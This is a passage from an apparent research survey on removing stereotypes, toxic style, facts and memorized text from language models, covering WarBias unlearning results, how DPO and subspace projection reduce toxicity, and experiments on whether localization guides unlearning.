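WarBias shows how easily training goes too far. Makovska and colleagues trained 48 *adapters*, small sets of added weights, for six models of 8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had a separate adapter for each combination of group, language and unlearning method. The two methods were BiasUnlearn and a form of gradient ascent with a penalty for changes on unrelated sentences. The researchers then tested the adapters on stereotypes that the training had not covered.

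The stereotype score fell with 46 of the 48 adapters, and the drop was statistically significant in 35 cases. However, a lower score is only an improvement if the model starts above 50% and ends close to it. In Ukrainian, Gemma-3-12B started at 74% for displaced people, but Llama-3.1-8B started at 36%, so any drop would make it less balanced. In English, most models started with no clear preference.

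Most of the Ukrainian adapters overshot 50%. Their scores ended between 20% and 35%, so the models now preferred the counter-stereotype about as strongly as a biased model prefers the stereotype. The largest drop was 50.9 points, with BiasUnlearn, and a drop that large must end below 50% from any starting score. Liu and colleagues had designed BiasUnlearn to prevent this overshooting. Its success on StereoSet evidently doesn't carry over to new groups and languages without adjustment, and Makovska and colleagues leave how to set the strength of the training for later work.

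The effect of overshoot depends on the counter-stereotype. In StereoSet, this is often the opposite trait, so an overcorrected model might refer to a nurse as a man by default. In WarBias, the counter-stereotype usually attributes an outcome to a person's circumstances instead of their group. A model that leans too far toward such explanations seems less harmful, although it could still reject a true statement about a particular veteran.

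The change also hardly carried over to the models' answers to questions. In one WarBias item, two tenants move out, one of them a displaced person, and the model is asked who damaged the furniture. The text gives no clue, and in this version of the test the model cannot answer "not enough information". Training changed the share of stereotyped answers by less than 6 percentage points in every case. Before training, the models favored the stereotyped answer in only four of the 24 combinations of model, language and group, all in English and about displaced people. In those four, the share fell by at most 3.3 points.

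The two formats gave conflicting results even before training. Gemma-3-12B preferred the stereotyped sentence about displaced people in 74% of the Ukrainian triplets, but chose the stereotyped answer to only 42% of the Ukrainian questions. Someone testing only with the triplets would have tried to reduce the bias, even though the questions showed a slight bias in the other direction.

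## Toxic style as a general tendency in wording

The Velling post calls her a lying, useless idiot, and nothing in that phrase is specific to her or to nurses. A model that learned to write this way could use the same words about a referee or a printer. Unlike a stereotype score, a toxicity score has no balance point in the middle of its scale, so lower is generally better. But the score depends on which text a classifier labels as abusive.

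### Scoring a continuation

Most of the research takes its prompts from one collection, *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). Gehman and colleagues took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the detector's scale from 0 to 1, cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt.

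Perspective API counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Its developers calibrated the score as a probability, so 0.5 means a text is as likely to be toxic as not. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) justify the usual threshold of 0.5 by its 88% agreement with human raters. That figure comes from 100 web documents that Gehman and colleagues judged themselves. On 100 texts generated by GPT-2, agreement was only 80%, and the correlation with their judgments was 0.65, compared with 0.83 for the web documents. The detector is therefore less reliable on the kind of text that these experiments score.

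A very slight cue can trigger toxic text. Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations per prompt from GPT-2, and at least one scored 0.5 or more for toxicity on 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the non-toxic ones. Some of the most reliable triggers were harmless, unfinished sentences ending in "full of" or an opening quotation mark.

Toxicity scores from different experiments are hard to compare. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), only 4.2% of GPT-2's outputs on RealToxicityPrompts scored 0.5 or more, and a method that steers the choice of each token reduced this to zero. The zero may not hold on the 1,199 prompts meant to provoke extreme toxicity, a much harder test on which GPT-2's average score is around 0.5. Perspective API has also changed over the years, so Saglam and Kalogerias rescored every older method they compared with their own. The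 service's last day is December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so this kind of rescoring will soon be impossible.

### The first account: a detour around toxic neurons

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave the first detailed account of how training makes a model less toxic. They studied GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 MLP neurons each. They trained a probe on labeled comments to find a toxicity direction, then looked for the neurons whose value vectors were most closely aligned with it.

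They projected each of these vectors through the model's output layer to see which words it favored. One favored obscenities, another favored "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and a third favored "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". Subtracting one of these vectors from the final-layer residual stream lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245.

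They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote the clean continuation $y_+$ normally, and the toxic one $y_-$ while the researchers pushed its activations toward the toxicity direction. For a prompt $x$, the loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

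where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when the clean continuation gains probability relative to the toxic one, compared with the original model. After training, the toxicity score was 0.208.

The toxic value vectors were still there. The weights after training had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with those before, but the toxic neurons were less active. Small changes in earlier layers had added up to an offset $\delta$ in the residual stream:

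$$m_i = \sigma\big(k_i\cdot(x+\delta)\big), \qquad k_i\cdot\delta < 0 \text{ for toxic neurons}.$$

The offset moves the residual stream away from the toxic neurons' keys, so their value vectors contribute less. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the toxic neurons without removing them. To check this, they made a few of these neurons easier to activate in the trained model, and toxicity returned to 0.458, about its original level.

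This is good evidence that DPO suppressed the abusive language without erasing the model's ability to produce it. It also shows that toxic neurons can bring that language back, but not that DPO's main effect was to reduce their activity.

### How much the most toxic neurons explain

Yang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether DPO works mainly by lowering the activations of toxic neurons. In four models, they took the 256 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to the toxicity direction and set their activations to their average values after DPO, leaving the rest of the original model unchanged. If DPO worked mainly through these neurons, this should have reproduced most of its effect.

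| Average toxicity score | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 most toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Share of DPO's effect explained | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |

In GPT-2, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.210, a drop of 0.335. Patching the 256 neurons lowered it to 0.465, a drop of 0.080, so these neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect. In Llama and Gemma, the share was only 2–3%. Lee and colleagues studied the same GPT-2 model, but its original score is higher here because Yang and colleagues used a different classifier, Detoxify.

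To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues looked at every MLP neuron. A neuron adds $m_i\,(v_i\cdot w)$ to the residual stream along the toxicity direction $w$, scaled to length 1. The activation $m_i$ can be slightly negative in these models, so a neuron whose value vector points away from toxicity can still add some. This gives four groups of neurons that can reduce toxicity:

| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Original contribution | Change that lowers toxicity |
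|---|---|---|---|
| Toward toxicity | Positive | Adds toxicity | Activation falls |
| Toward toxicity | Negative | Subtracts toxicity | Activation falls further below zero |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Subtracts toxicity | Activation rises |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Adds toxicity | Activation rises toward zero |

Lee and colleagues had considered only neurons from the top row. In Llama, patching all of the about 61,000 neurons in that row whose contribution had fallen lowered the score only to 0.488, no further than patching 256 did. Also patching the other three groups, one after another, lowered it to 0.278. In GPT-2, the largest drop, from 0.407 to 0.216, came from adding the neurons in the bottom row.

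Small shifts in many neurons can have a large effect because the residual stream adds them together. After DPO, just over half of Llama's 458,752 neurons contributed less toxicity than before, and the others contributed more. If 240,000 neurons each lowered the total by one unit and 219,000 each raised it by one, the net reduction would be 21,000 units, about 82 times what 256 neurons could achieve at the same rate. The real shifts vary in size, but this example illustrates why looking only at the most toxic neurons misses most of the change.

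The pattern of shifts within each of the four groups follows from how Yang and colleagues defined the groups, so the groups are less of a discovery than they seem. They put a neuron in a group only if its contribution to toxicity had fallen. Since DPO hardly changed the value vectors, a neuron that points toward toxicity and now contributes less must have a lower activation. The selection also left out the neurons whose contribution DPO had increased, which helps explain why patching all four groups lowered toxicity further than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, to 0.139 and 0.138.

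A further experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't use the DPO model. Yang and colleagues sorted neurons only by alignment and original activation, took the 55% in each group that were most similar to the toxicity direction, and changed their activations by 1% in the direction that lowers toxicity. The scores fell to 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, all as low as DPO's or lower. But in Llama, a measure of how closely the model's continuations match real Wikipedia sentences also fell, from 0.225 to 0.196, while DPO kept it at 0.221.

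The shifts are widespread but uneven. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) plotted the size of each neuron's activation change in GPT-2 against its alignment with the toxicity direction. The curve was U-shaped, with the largest changes in the neurons that pointed most strongly toward or away from toxicity. Yang and colleagues had found almost no correlation between shift and alignment and called the shifts largely random, but a correlation coefficient can be near zero even when the relationship is U-shaped.

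Sepahvand and colleagues also proposed a training method whose changes are more concentrated than DPO's. A small classifier is trained to distinguish tokens in toxic continuations from those in harmless ones using their final-layer vectors, and the language model is trained to make the classifier fail. On a sample prompt, this method mainly changed the vectors of toxic tokens in the later layers, while DPO made smaller changes across more tokens and layers. In GPT-2 Medium, both methods reached similar toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts, 0.206 and 0.224. The wide spread of DPO's small changes therefore reflects the training method at least as much as the way the model stores toxicity. Lee and colleagues suspected the same and pointed to the term in DPO that discourages departures from the original model.

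### Toxic output from harmless-looking neurons

Deleting neurons gives more direct evidence about how a model stores toxicity than studying DPO does. *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) suppressed the most toxic neurons in GPT-2 Medium, and toxicity fell by less than 0.08. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test by removing the 500 most toxic value vectors, which lowered the toxicity score by 0.08 in GPT-2 and by 0.04 in the newer Qwen3-0.6B.

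They explain this by the sign of the activations. One GPT-2 neuron looks harmless because its value vector promotes tokens such as "stabilized" and "helps", but it promotes "maniac" and "nonsense" when its activation is negative. Deleting neurons whose value vectors look toxic leaves neurons like this one in place, and their combined output can still point in the toxic direction.

GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 value vectors in a residual stream of only 1,024 dimensions. After 500 are deleted, the remaining 97,804 almost certainly still span the whole space, so each deleted vector equals some weighted sum of them. Toxic output can therefore be rebuilt from the remaining vectors, but this doesn't show that the model does so in practice. Toxicity may also have survived the deletion because attention heads contribute to it.

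On this view, the target for removal is a *subspace*, a set of directions together with all their combinations. Several directions are needed because toxicity isn't uniform. When Yang and colleagues extracted the three main directions from the 128 most toxic neurons in GPT-2 Medium, one corresponded to strong obscenities, one to milder insults and one to sexual terms. About 75% of the model's value vectors pointed toward toxicity along at least one of these directions and away from it along another, and a single probe direction averages over such differences.

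Duan and colleagues find the subspace by running pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and comparing the MLP outputs in every layer. From the differences they extract candidate directions, and keep those whose highest-scoring tokens include many words from a list of bad words. The main components of these directions, $u_1,\dots,u_r$, form the subspace. The method then removes it from the output weights of the MLP blocks:

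$$W_{\text{clean}} = \Big(I - \sum_{j=1}^{r} u_j u_j^{\top}\Big)\,W.$$

After this, no MLP neuron in an edited layer can write anything along those directions, whatever the sign of its activation.

The method uses one subspace for the whole model, on the theory that layers share their toxic directions. One argument for this is weak because it relies on reading every layer through the same output matrix. Duan and colleagues multiplied a toxic direction from a middle layer by 100 and added it to average activations from early and late layers, and the highest-scoring tokens became obscene. With a shared output matrix, a large enough multiple of that direction would give obscene tokens at any layer. Better evidence is that the most toxic directions from layers 14, 15, 18, 20 and 21 of GPT-2 were nearly parallel. In the newer study, some layers had clearly different directions, which is a reason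 to combine several directions or to act on several layers at once, as the toxicity objective of Atil and colleagues does.

In four models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, removing the subspace lowered average toxicity from 0.42–0.47 to 0.21–0.25 and raised perplexity by 5–15%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left toxicity at 0.41–0.47, so the choice of directions matters. The toxicity subspace may have been incomplete, since about half of the toxicity score remained after its removal and a list of bad words can only find directions that favor words on the list.

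### Training on more abuse

If a model's toxicity comes from its training data, the obvious remedy is to filter the data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that this can make whatever toxicity remains harder to remove. Their idea is that a model gives rare features less space of their own. When there are more features than dimensions, some directions have to overlap, and the overlap for a feature $i$ with unit direction $v_i$ is

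$$E_i = \max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|.$$

If the toxicity direction overlaps with the direction of an unrelated feature, steering away from toxicity also disturbs that feature. In a toy transformer with 12 features and 4 dimensions, such overlap fell sharply for rare features as Li and colleagues added more examples of them.

Li and colleagues then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. They used the same amount of text from C4, a filtered web collection, in each version and added posts from the forum 4chan in proportions from 0% to 25%. The training sets contained 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained each version twice with different random seeds.

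Probes on the attention heads detected toxicity more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model. The average gain was about one percentage point, but more heads reached high accuracy, and steering uses those heads. In the model trained with 4chan text, about 11 of the 50 tokens nearest to the toxicity direction were toxic words, compared with 6 in the clean model.

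Li and colleagues steered 30 heads at three strengths. They used Perspective API to score the outputs from 0 to 100 on RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen. ToxiGen is a set of texts about 13 social groups that includes implicit hate speech. The last column shows the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

| Training data and treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
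| Clean, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The 4chan text made the model more toxic before treatment but easier to detoxify. With weak steering, the model trained on 4chan was less toxic than the clean one on both tests, at almost the same loss. DPO shows the same pattern, which suggests that the benefit isn't limited to steering. At higher steering strengths, the advantage is less clear. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model raised loss by about the same amount. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more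 toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

Steered models became less toxic as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%. Beyond that they became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered clean model. DPO worked best at 10–15%. Li and colleagues say that developers should determine the right share by experiment, and results from a model of this size give little basis for estimating it in larger ones.

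The direction may also represent something other than toxicity. 4chan differs from C4 in many ways besides abuse, including slang and topics. A model trained on both could learn a direction that separates forum posts from edited web pages, and steering away from it would make the output more like C4 in general. Adding the same amount of text from a polite but equally distinctive forum would have tested this.

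The result resembles the finding that paraphrased facts were both easier to recall and easier to unlearn. In both cases, training that strengthened the content in the output also made that content easier to target. The clean model, trained without 4chan and with filtered web text, still scored 41.4 on ToxiGen, so leaving out the most abusive documents does not produce a model free of toxicity.

### Is "style" the right word?

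A toxicity score combines at least three things: vocabulary, such as slurs and obscenities; a hostile attitude toward someone; and demeaning content, which a writer can phrase politely. Only the choice of words is style in the ordinary sense.

These experiments in large part measure vocabulary. Given the prompt "Holy", GPT-2 wrote an obscenity followed by "I'm so glad I got this book", which is crude but friendly. The DPO model wrote "cow, this is a great book!" Yang and colleagues also repeated their 1% edit without a probe, using the difference between the average embedding of five swear words and that of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". These ten words gave 70–88% of the reduction achieved with the probe at the same settings.

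Banning offensive words reduces toxic output only slightly. When Gehman and colleagues prevented GPT-2 from producing any word on a list of profanity and slurs, the share of non-toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 48% to 43%. A method that used a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activations reduced the share to 17%, but it was tested with 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25, which by itself lowers the chance of a toxic one. GPT-2 can evidently produce toxic text without the banned words. This supports treating toxicity as a general tendency, since a fixed set of stored words would have been easier to block.

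It is doubtful that toxic style is a single disposition. Li and colleagues tested an older method that labels each training text as toxic or non-toxic and then prompts the model with the non-toxic label. In their clean model, this lowered the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 19.0 but the RealToxicityPrompts score only from 31.2 to 30.1. Success on one test therefore doesn't guarantee success on the other. This doesn't prove that abuse of social groups and general rudeness have separate causes, because the two sets of prompts differ in form as well as in subject.

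Polite contempt is the hardest case. The sentence "Dana is a sweet girl, but nurses like her shouldn't be trusted with decisions" contains no insult that a word list would catch. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) identifies toxic tokens by deleting each one and checking whether the sentence's toxicity score drops far enough. Deleting any one word from the sentence about Dana may barely lower the score, because the contempt is in the claim as a whole. The sentence depends on an association between nurses and poor judgment, so a stereotype test is more likely to detect it than a toxicity test. "Toxic style" is therefore a reasonable name for insulting and abusive wording, but a low toxicity score doesn't show that a model has stopped demeaning people.

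The classifiers also make the opposite mistake. Gehman and colleagues cite research showing that toxicity detectors overestimate toxicity in sentences such as "I'm a gay man" and in text written in African American English. A model trained to lower its toxicity score could therefore learn to avoid mentioning gay people or writing in that dialect, and the lower score would look like an improvement.

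## Does knowing where content is stored show how to remove it?

If facts depend on a lookup at a person's name and toxicity on small contributions from hundreds of thousands of neurons, it seems natural to give each its own removal method. The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Models store passages, facts, stereotyped associations and toxic style differently.
2. A removal method works by acting on the place where the model stores the content.
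3. Each kind of content therefore needs its own removal method.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Content stored in different places requires changing different weights, but developers could apply the same training objective to each set. The conclusion could also be true for reasons unrelated to storage. For example, training against a stereotype, unlike training against a fact, has to stop at a balance point, wherever the model stores them.

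Most direct tests of the idea that removal works by acting on storage have used facts.

### Editing a fact in the wrong layer

The best-known challenge came from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. To locate each fact they used causal tracing, the method that had pointed Meng and colleagues to the middle MLP layers. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle. Random noise added to the embeddings of the name lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then copy the undisturbed MLP outputs from a few neighboring layers into the noisy run and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

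$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

They also edited each fact at nine layers with ROME, a method that changes one MLP matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If the location of a fact shows where to edit it, edits should work best in layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero.

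The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the causal tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. This comparison is a little unfair to tracing, because ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible change on average in every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation was probably between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to explain. But across several editing methods and goals, where the layer alone explained an average of only 58.5% of the variation, tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. One of those goals, making the correct answer less likely, is close to unlearning.

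Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream. If so, a developer could change the model's answer about Dana Velling's employer without changing the weights that hold the fact. However, such an edit would only suppress the fact, and the experiment did not test whether the original fact was still in the weights. The experiment shows that a fact's location is a poor guide to changing the model's answer, but not whether location matters for erasing the fact.

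### Finding memorized passages

Localization might also fail to guide removal because the search found the wrong place. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested this by choosing the location themselves. They fine-tuned a random 0.1% or 1% of a model's value vectors until the model memorized a sentence about something that had become well known in 2021, such as a virus variant. They then tested whether five search methods could find the neurons belonging to those vectors, and all did far better than chance. The best method learns which neurons to switch off together. When the sentence was stored in 0.1% of the vectors and the method could select 0.5% of the neurons, it found more than 80% of the correct neurons in three of four models.

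They then applied the methods to passages that models had memorized in their original training. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons that the best method selected for a passage lowered accuracy by 57.7 percentage points on that passage's tokens and by 14.7 points on other memorized passages. Switching off random neurons made almost no difference to either. The model received the correct preceding text at every token, so an early mistake could not make the rest of the passage look forgotten.

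A second method, which Voria and colleagues later used on stereotypes, was less effective but more selective. It lowered accuracy by 32.3 points on the target passage and 4.9 on the others. In GPT-2-XL, the damage from the best method often fell on related text. Removing one mailing address affected other addresses, and similar interference occurred among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether the search was imprecise or the model uses some of the same neurons for related passages. If the passages share neurons, even a perfect search would not make it possible to remove one passage alone.

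### Looking up a fact and putting it into words

Later work suggests that the usefulness of localization depends on which components researchers look for. Causal tracing ranks components by their effect on the output. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that such rankings favor components that turn stored information into an answer in a particular format. They wanted to edit the step before this, the fact lookup, which adds information about a subject to the vector for its name.

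Their main dataset contained 1,567 athletes, each of whom played one of three sports. They trained probes to recognize an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and selected the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. For more varied facts, they first found the components that act directly on the answer, then selected the MLP layers that influence the answer through those components. They fine-tuned the models to give false answers by changing only the selected layers, and compared the results with those from editing the same number of weights in other components. The models were Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

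When the researchers changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, only the lookup edits carried over well to multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on the new answers was more than 40% higher than when they edited other components. They then retrained the edited models on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits.

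The account of factual recall could explain this. An edit to the extraction step might stop the model from completing "Dana Velling works at" but leave "Harrow Lake" in the vector for her name, where a multiple-choice question could still bring it out. An edit to the lookup step should keep the hospital's name out of that vector. Consistent with this, probes could still read the original sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy after edits guided by causal tracing.

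The probe result is the weakest evidence, because Guo and colleagues also used probes to choose which layers to edit. The multiple-choice and relearning tests don't have this problem, but the relearning result comes from only one task. On the other tasks, the facts returned too easily or hardly at all, whichever components had been edited. The advantage was also small when the researchers changed every athlete in one sport to golf.

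This partly reconciles the paper with Hase and colleagues, since both found causal tracing a poor guide. It suggests that localization helps when it identifies a step that every route to the answer depends on. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) also distinguishes causal involvement from editable storage. It combines causal tracing with tests on the weights to remove people's identities from models that process images and text.

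Finding a lookup step requires understanding the mechanism, and research has not explained stereotypes and toxicity in as much detail as factual recall. It is not clear what would correspond to a lookup step in a model's tendency to insult people. For now, the advice to edit the lookup step therefore applies only to facts.

### Facts placed in known weights

When a model learns facts through ordinary training, nobody can check whether unlearning changed the weights that store them. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models that make this check possible. They further trained open OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided these people into six groups and assigned each group its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, the only weights that text about that group could change.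 Unlearning was meant to remove the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

An unlearning method's score measures how well its weight changes distinguish the weights assigned to the forget groups from all others, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO (a simplified form of negative preference optimization), scored only 0.515. It still suppressed the addresses almost as well as a method that was given the right weights and changed only those, which scored 0.915. Two methods designed to locate knowledge before changing it were less precise than SimNPO and caused less forgetting.

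So a method can remove content from the output without acting mainly on the weights that store it. However, the test made suppression easier because the forget and retain sets always covered different kinds of detail. For example, a method that blocked everyone's email addresses would not have lost points on a retain set of phone numbers.

Knowing the location mattered more when the researchers tried to recover the email addresses. They trained the unlearned models to answer questions about other people's details, then prompted them 200 times for each of 100 forgotten people. The method given the right weights leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO was equally resistant to leaking phone numbers and driver's licenses.

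The result is also an optimistic estimate of what perfect localization could achieve, because Boglioni and colleagues had stored information about the people to forget and the people to retain in separate weights. In an ordinary model, the two sets of information might share weights, and then even knowing exactly where they are stored would not make it possible to change one without affecting the other.

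### When a known location gives the wrong advice

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, tested the choice of weights more directly. They put invented facts into Qwen2.5-7B through known sets of weights, either in the model itself or in an adapter. A search for these weights scored 0.981 on the same scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then compared unlearning through the adapter with unlearning through the model's own weights, scoring each by how much the model forgot minus the damage to other behavior.

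The adapter gave the better result for 35 of 36 facts, but the better place to intervene matched where the fact was stored in only 17 cases. About that many matches would be expected if half the facts were stored in each place and the adapter almost always gave the better result. The experiment therefore shows that one way of intervening can be better regardless of where a fact is stored. It provides less evidence about how to choose among the model's own weights.

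A second experiment made that comparison in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The researchers used ten existing or simple ways to choose about 6 million MLP weights, then trained only those weights to make the model forget. Under both training objectives, a random choice did better on average than a choice based on storage, and better than seven of the nine non-random choices. *SoK* describes an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which unlearning worked equally well on randomly selected regions.

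Qian and colleagues propose to choose weights by the predicted effect of changing them. For each small group of weights $g$, they estimate what the first training step would do if it changed only that group:

$$s(g)=\frac{e_F-\max(e_R,\,e_P,\,0)}{|e_N|+\epsilon}.$$

Here $e_F$ is the predicted gain in forgetting, $e_R$ and $e_P$ are the predicted damage to the retain set and to other protected behavior, and $e_N$ is the change on neutral text. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A group of weights scores high if changing it would affect the target and little else, whether or not it stores the target.

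With this score and an optional revision of the choice late in training, the average result beat the storage-based choice by 0.033 under one objective and 0.162 under the other, but it beat the random choice by only 0.005 and 0.007. The sets of weights selected for the two objectives had only about a quarter of their weights in common. This dependence on the objective suggests that storage alone does not determine where to intervene.

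But the forgetting score measures only how the model behaves after unlearning, with no attempt to recover the facts. Based on the evidence from LACUNA, choosing the right location is most likely to matter for resisting such attempts.

### Components that change during training

A location can also go out of date while the model trains. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked the circuits for several tasks in Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B during fine-tuning. The important components kept changing, especially in attention, even on tasks the model had already mastered. A search before training would miss components that become important later, and freezing those components might hinder training.

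The unlearning experiments compared training only the located components with training all components or a random set of the same size. The targets were biological knowledge from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the prompt. In the table, forgetting is 1 minus accuracy on the target, and the last column shows accuracy on a separate set of science questions.

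| Target | Components trained | Forgetting | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological knowledge | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| Biological knowledge | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| Biological knowledge | Located | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Induction | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Induction | Located | 0.955 | 0.367 |

Restricting training to fewer components increased forgetting on both targets, but choosing those components at random produced most of the same gain. Localization added 0.020 to forgetting for biological knowledge and only 0.003 for induction. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater stability of the MLP layers, on which knowledge mainly depends. If they are right, how much localization helps depends on the kind of content. The differences are small, though, and two targets are too few to establish a pattern.

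### Different instruments for different content

One problem with the claim that models store the four kinds of content differently is that researchers have mostly studied those kinds with different methods, and often in different models.

| Content | Common instruments | Models often studied |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | Gradients, ablation, attention patterns | GPT-Neo 125M, Pythia |
| Facts | Activation patching, blocked attention | GPT-2, GPT-J, Llama 3, Qwen |
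| Stereotyped associations | Attribution of outputs to neurons, probes | BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 3 |
| Toxic style | Probes, words favored by value vectors | GPT-2 Medium, Llama 3, Gemma 2 |

A study's method partly determines what it can find. A linear probe returns a direction, so a study of toxicity that relies on one will describe toxicity as a direction. A search for neurons returns a list of neurons, even if the behavior depends on many more that fall below the search's threshold. If facts appear to be in neurons and toxicity in a direction, the difference could therefore come from the methods as much as from the model.

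This problem arises even within one kind of content. Chang and colleagues looked for memorized passages only in MLP neurons, while Dentan and colleagues looked only at attention weights, partly because others had already studied the MLP layers. Neither study could have found the components that the other examined. The choice of method can also make different kinds of content look alike. The similarity that Voria and colleagues found between stereotypes and facts in BERT may come from using a method designed to find fact neurons.

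Methods for locating content also differ in whether they identify causes. D'Souza removed what a stereotype probe relied on and hardly changed the model's preferences. Eichin and colleagues stopped recitation by zeroing a tiny share of weights, chosen for their effect on memorized text. Because the two studies chose what to remove in different ways, their results don't show that stereotypes are spread out and passages are concentrated. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that the most toxic neurons explained only a small share of DPO's effect, but they chose those neurons by alignment with a probe, not by their effect on the output.

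### One instrument for all four

A fair comparison would use one model with public training data and the same instruments for every kind of content. The prompts would need a common measure, such as the difference in log probability between a target word and an alternative:

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{target}) - \log p(\text{alternative}).$$

For a memorized passage, the target would be the next word. The pairs could be the correct hospital and a wrong one for a fact, "she" and "he" after "nurse" for an association, and an insult and a neutral word for toxic style. Researchers would patch every attention head and MLP layer in turn and record how much $\Delta$ changes. They would need to match the prompts for length and the words for frequency, or they might mistake a difference in wording for a difference in storage.

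They would then compare the most important components across the four kinds. Splitting each set of prompts in half would show how much overlap to expect within a single kind. A 30% overlap between facts and stereotypes would mean little if two random halves of the facts overlapped by only 35%. Repeating the search with a second method would show whether the differences depend on the method.

To connect storage with removal, researchers would also have to remove each target through its own components, through those of the other three kinds, and through random components of the same size. If each target were easiest to remove through its own components, and stayed removed after further training, both premises would gain strong support. If the components for toxicity worked just as well for removing a hospital's name, location would be a poor guide to removal even if the model stored the two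 differently. Scoring a single next word suits a fact better than toxic style, which may develop over a whole sentence, so the study would also need to score longer continuations.

Chen and colleagues come fairly close to the first half of this design. They used the same method to look for circuits in the same models across 15 datasets, which included factual questions, arithmetic, sentiment and gendered pronouns, but not memorized passages, toxic continuations or stereotypes of the kind in StereoSet. They found that knowledge relied mainly on MLP layers and skills relied more on attention, which is some evidence that real differences can appear when the method is held constant. Toxic style and stereotypes are not clearly either knowledge or skills, so this result does not predict which component they would rely on more.

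## The same removal method tried on different kinds of content

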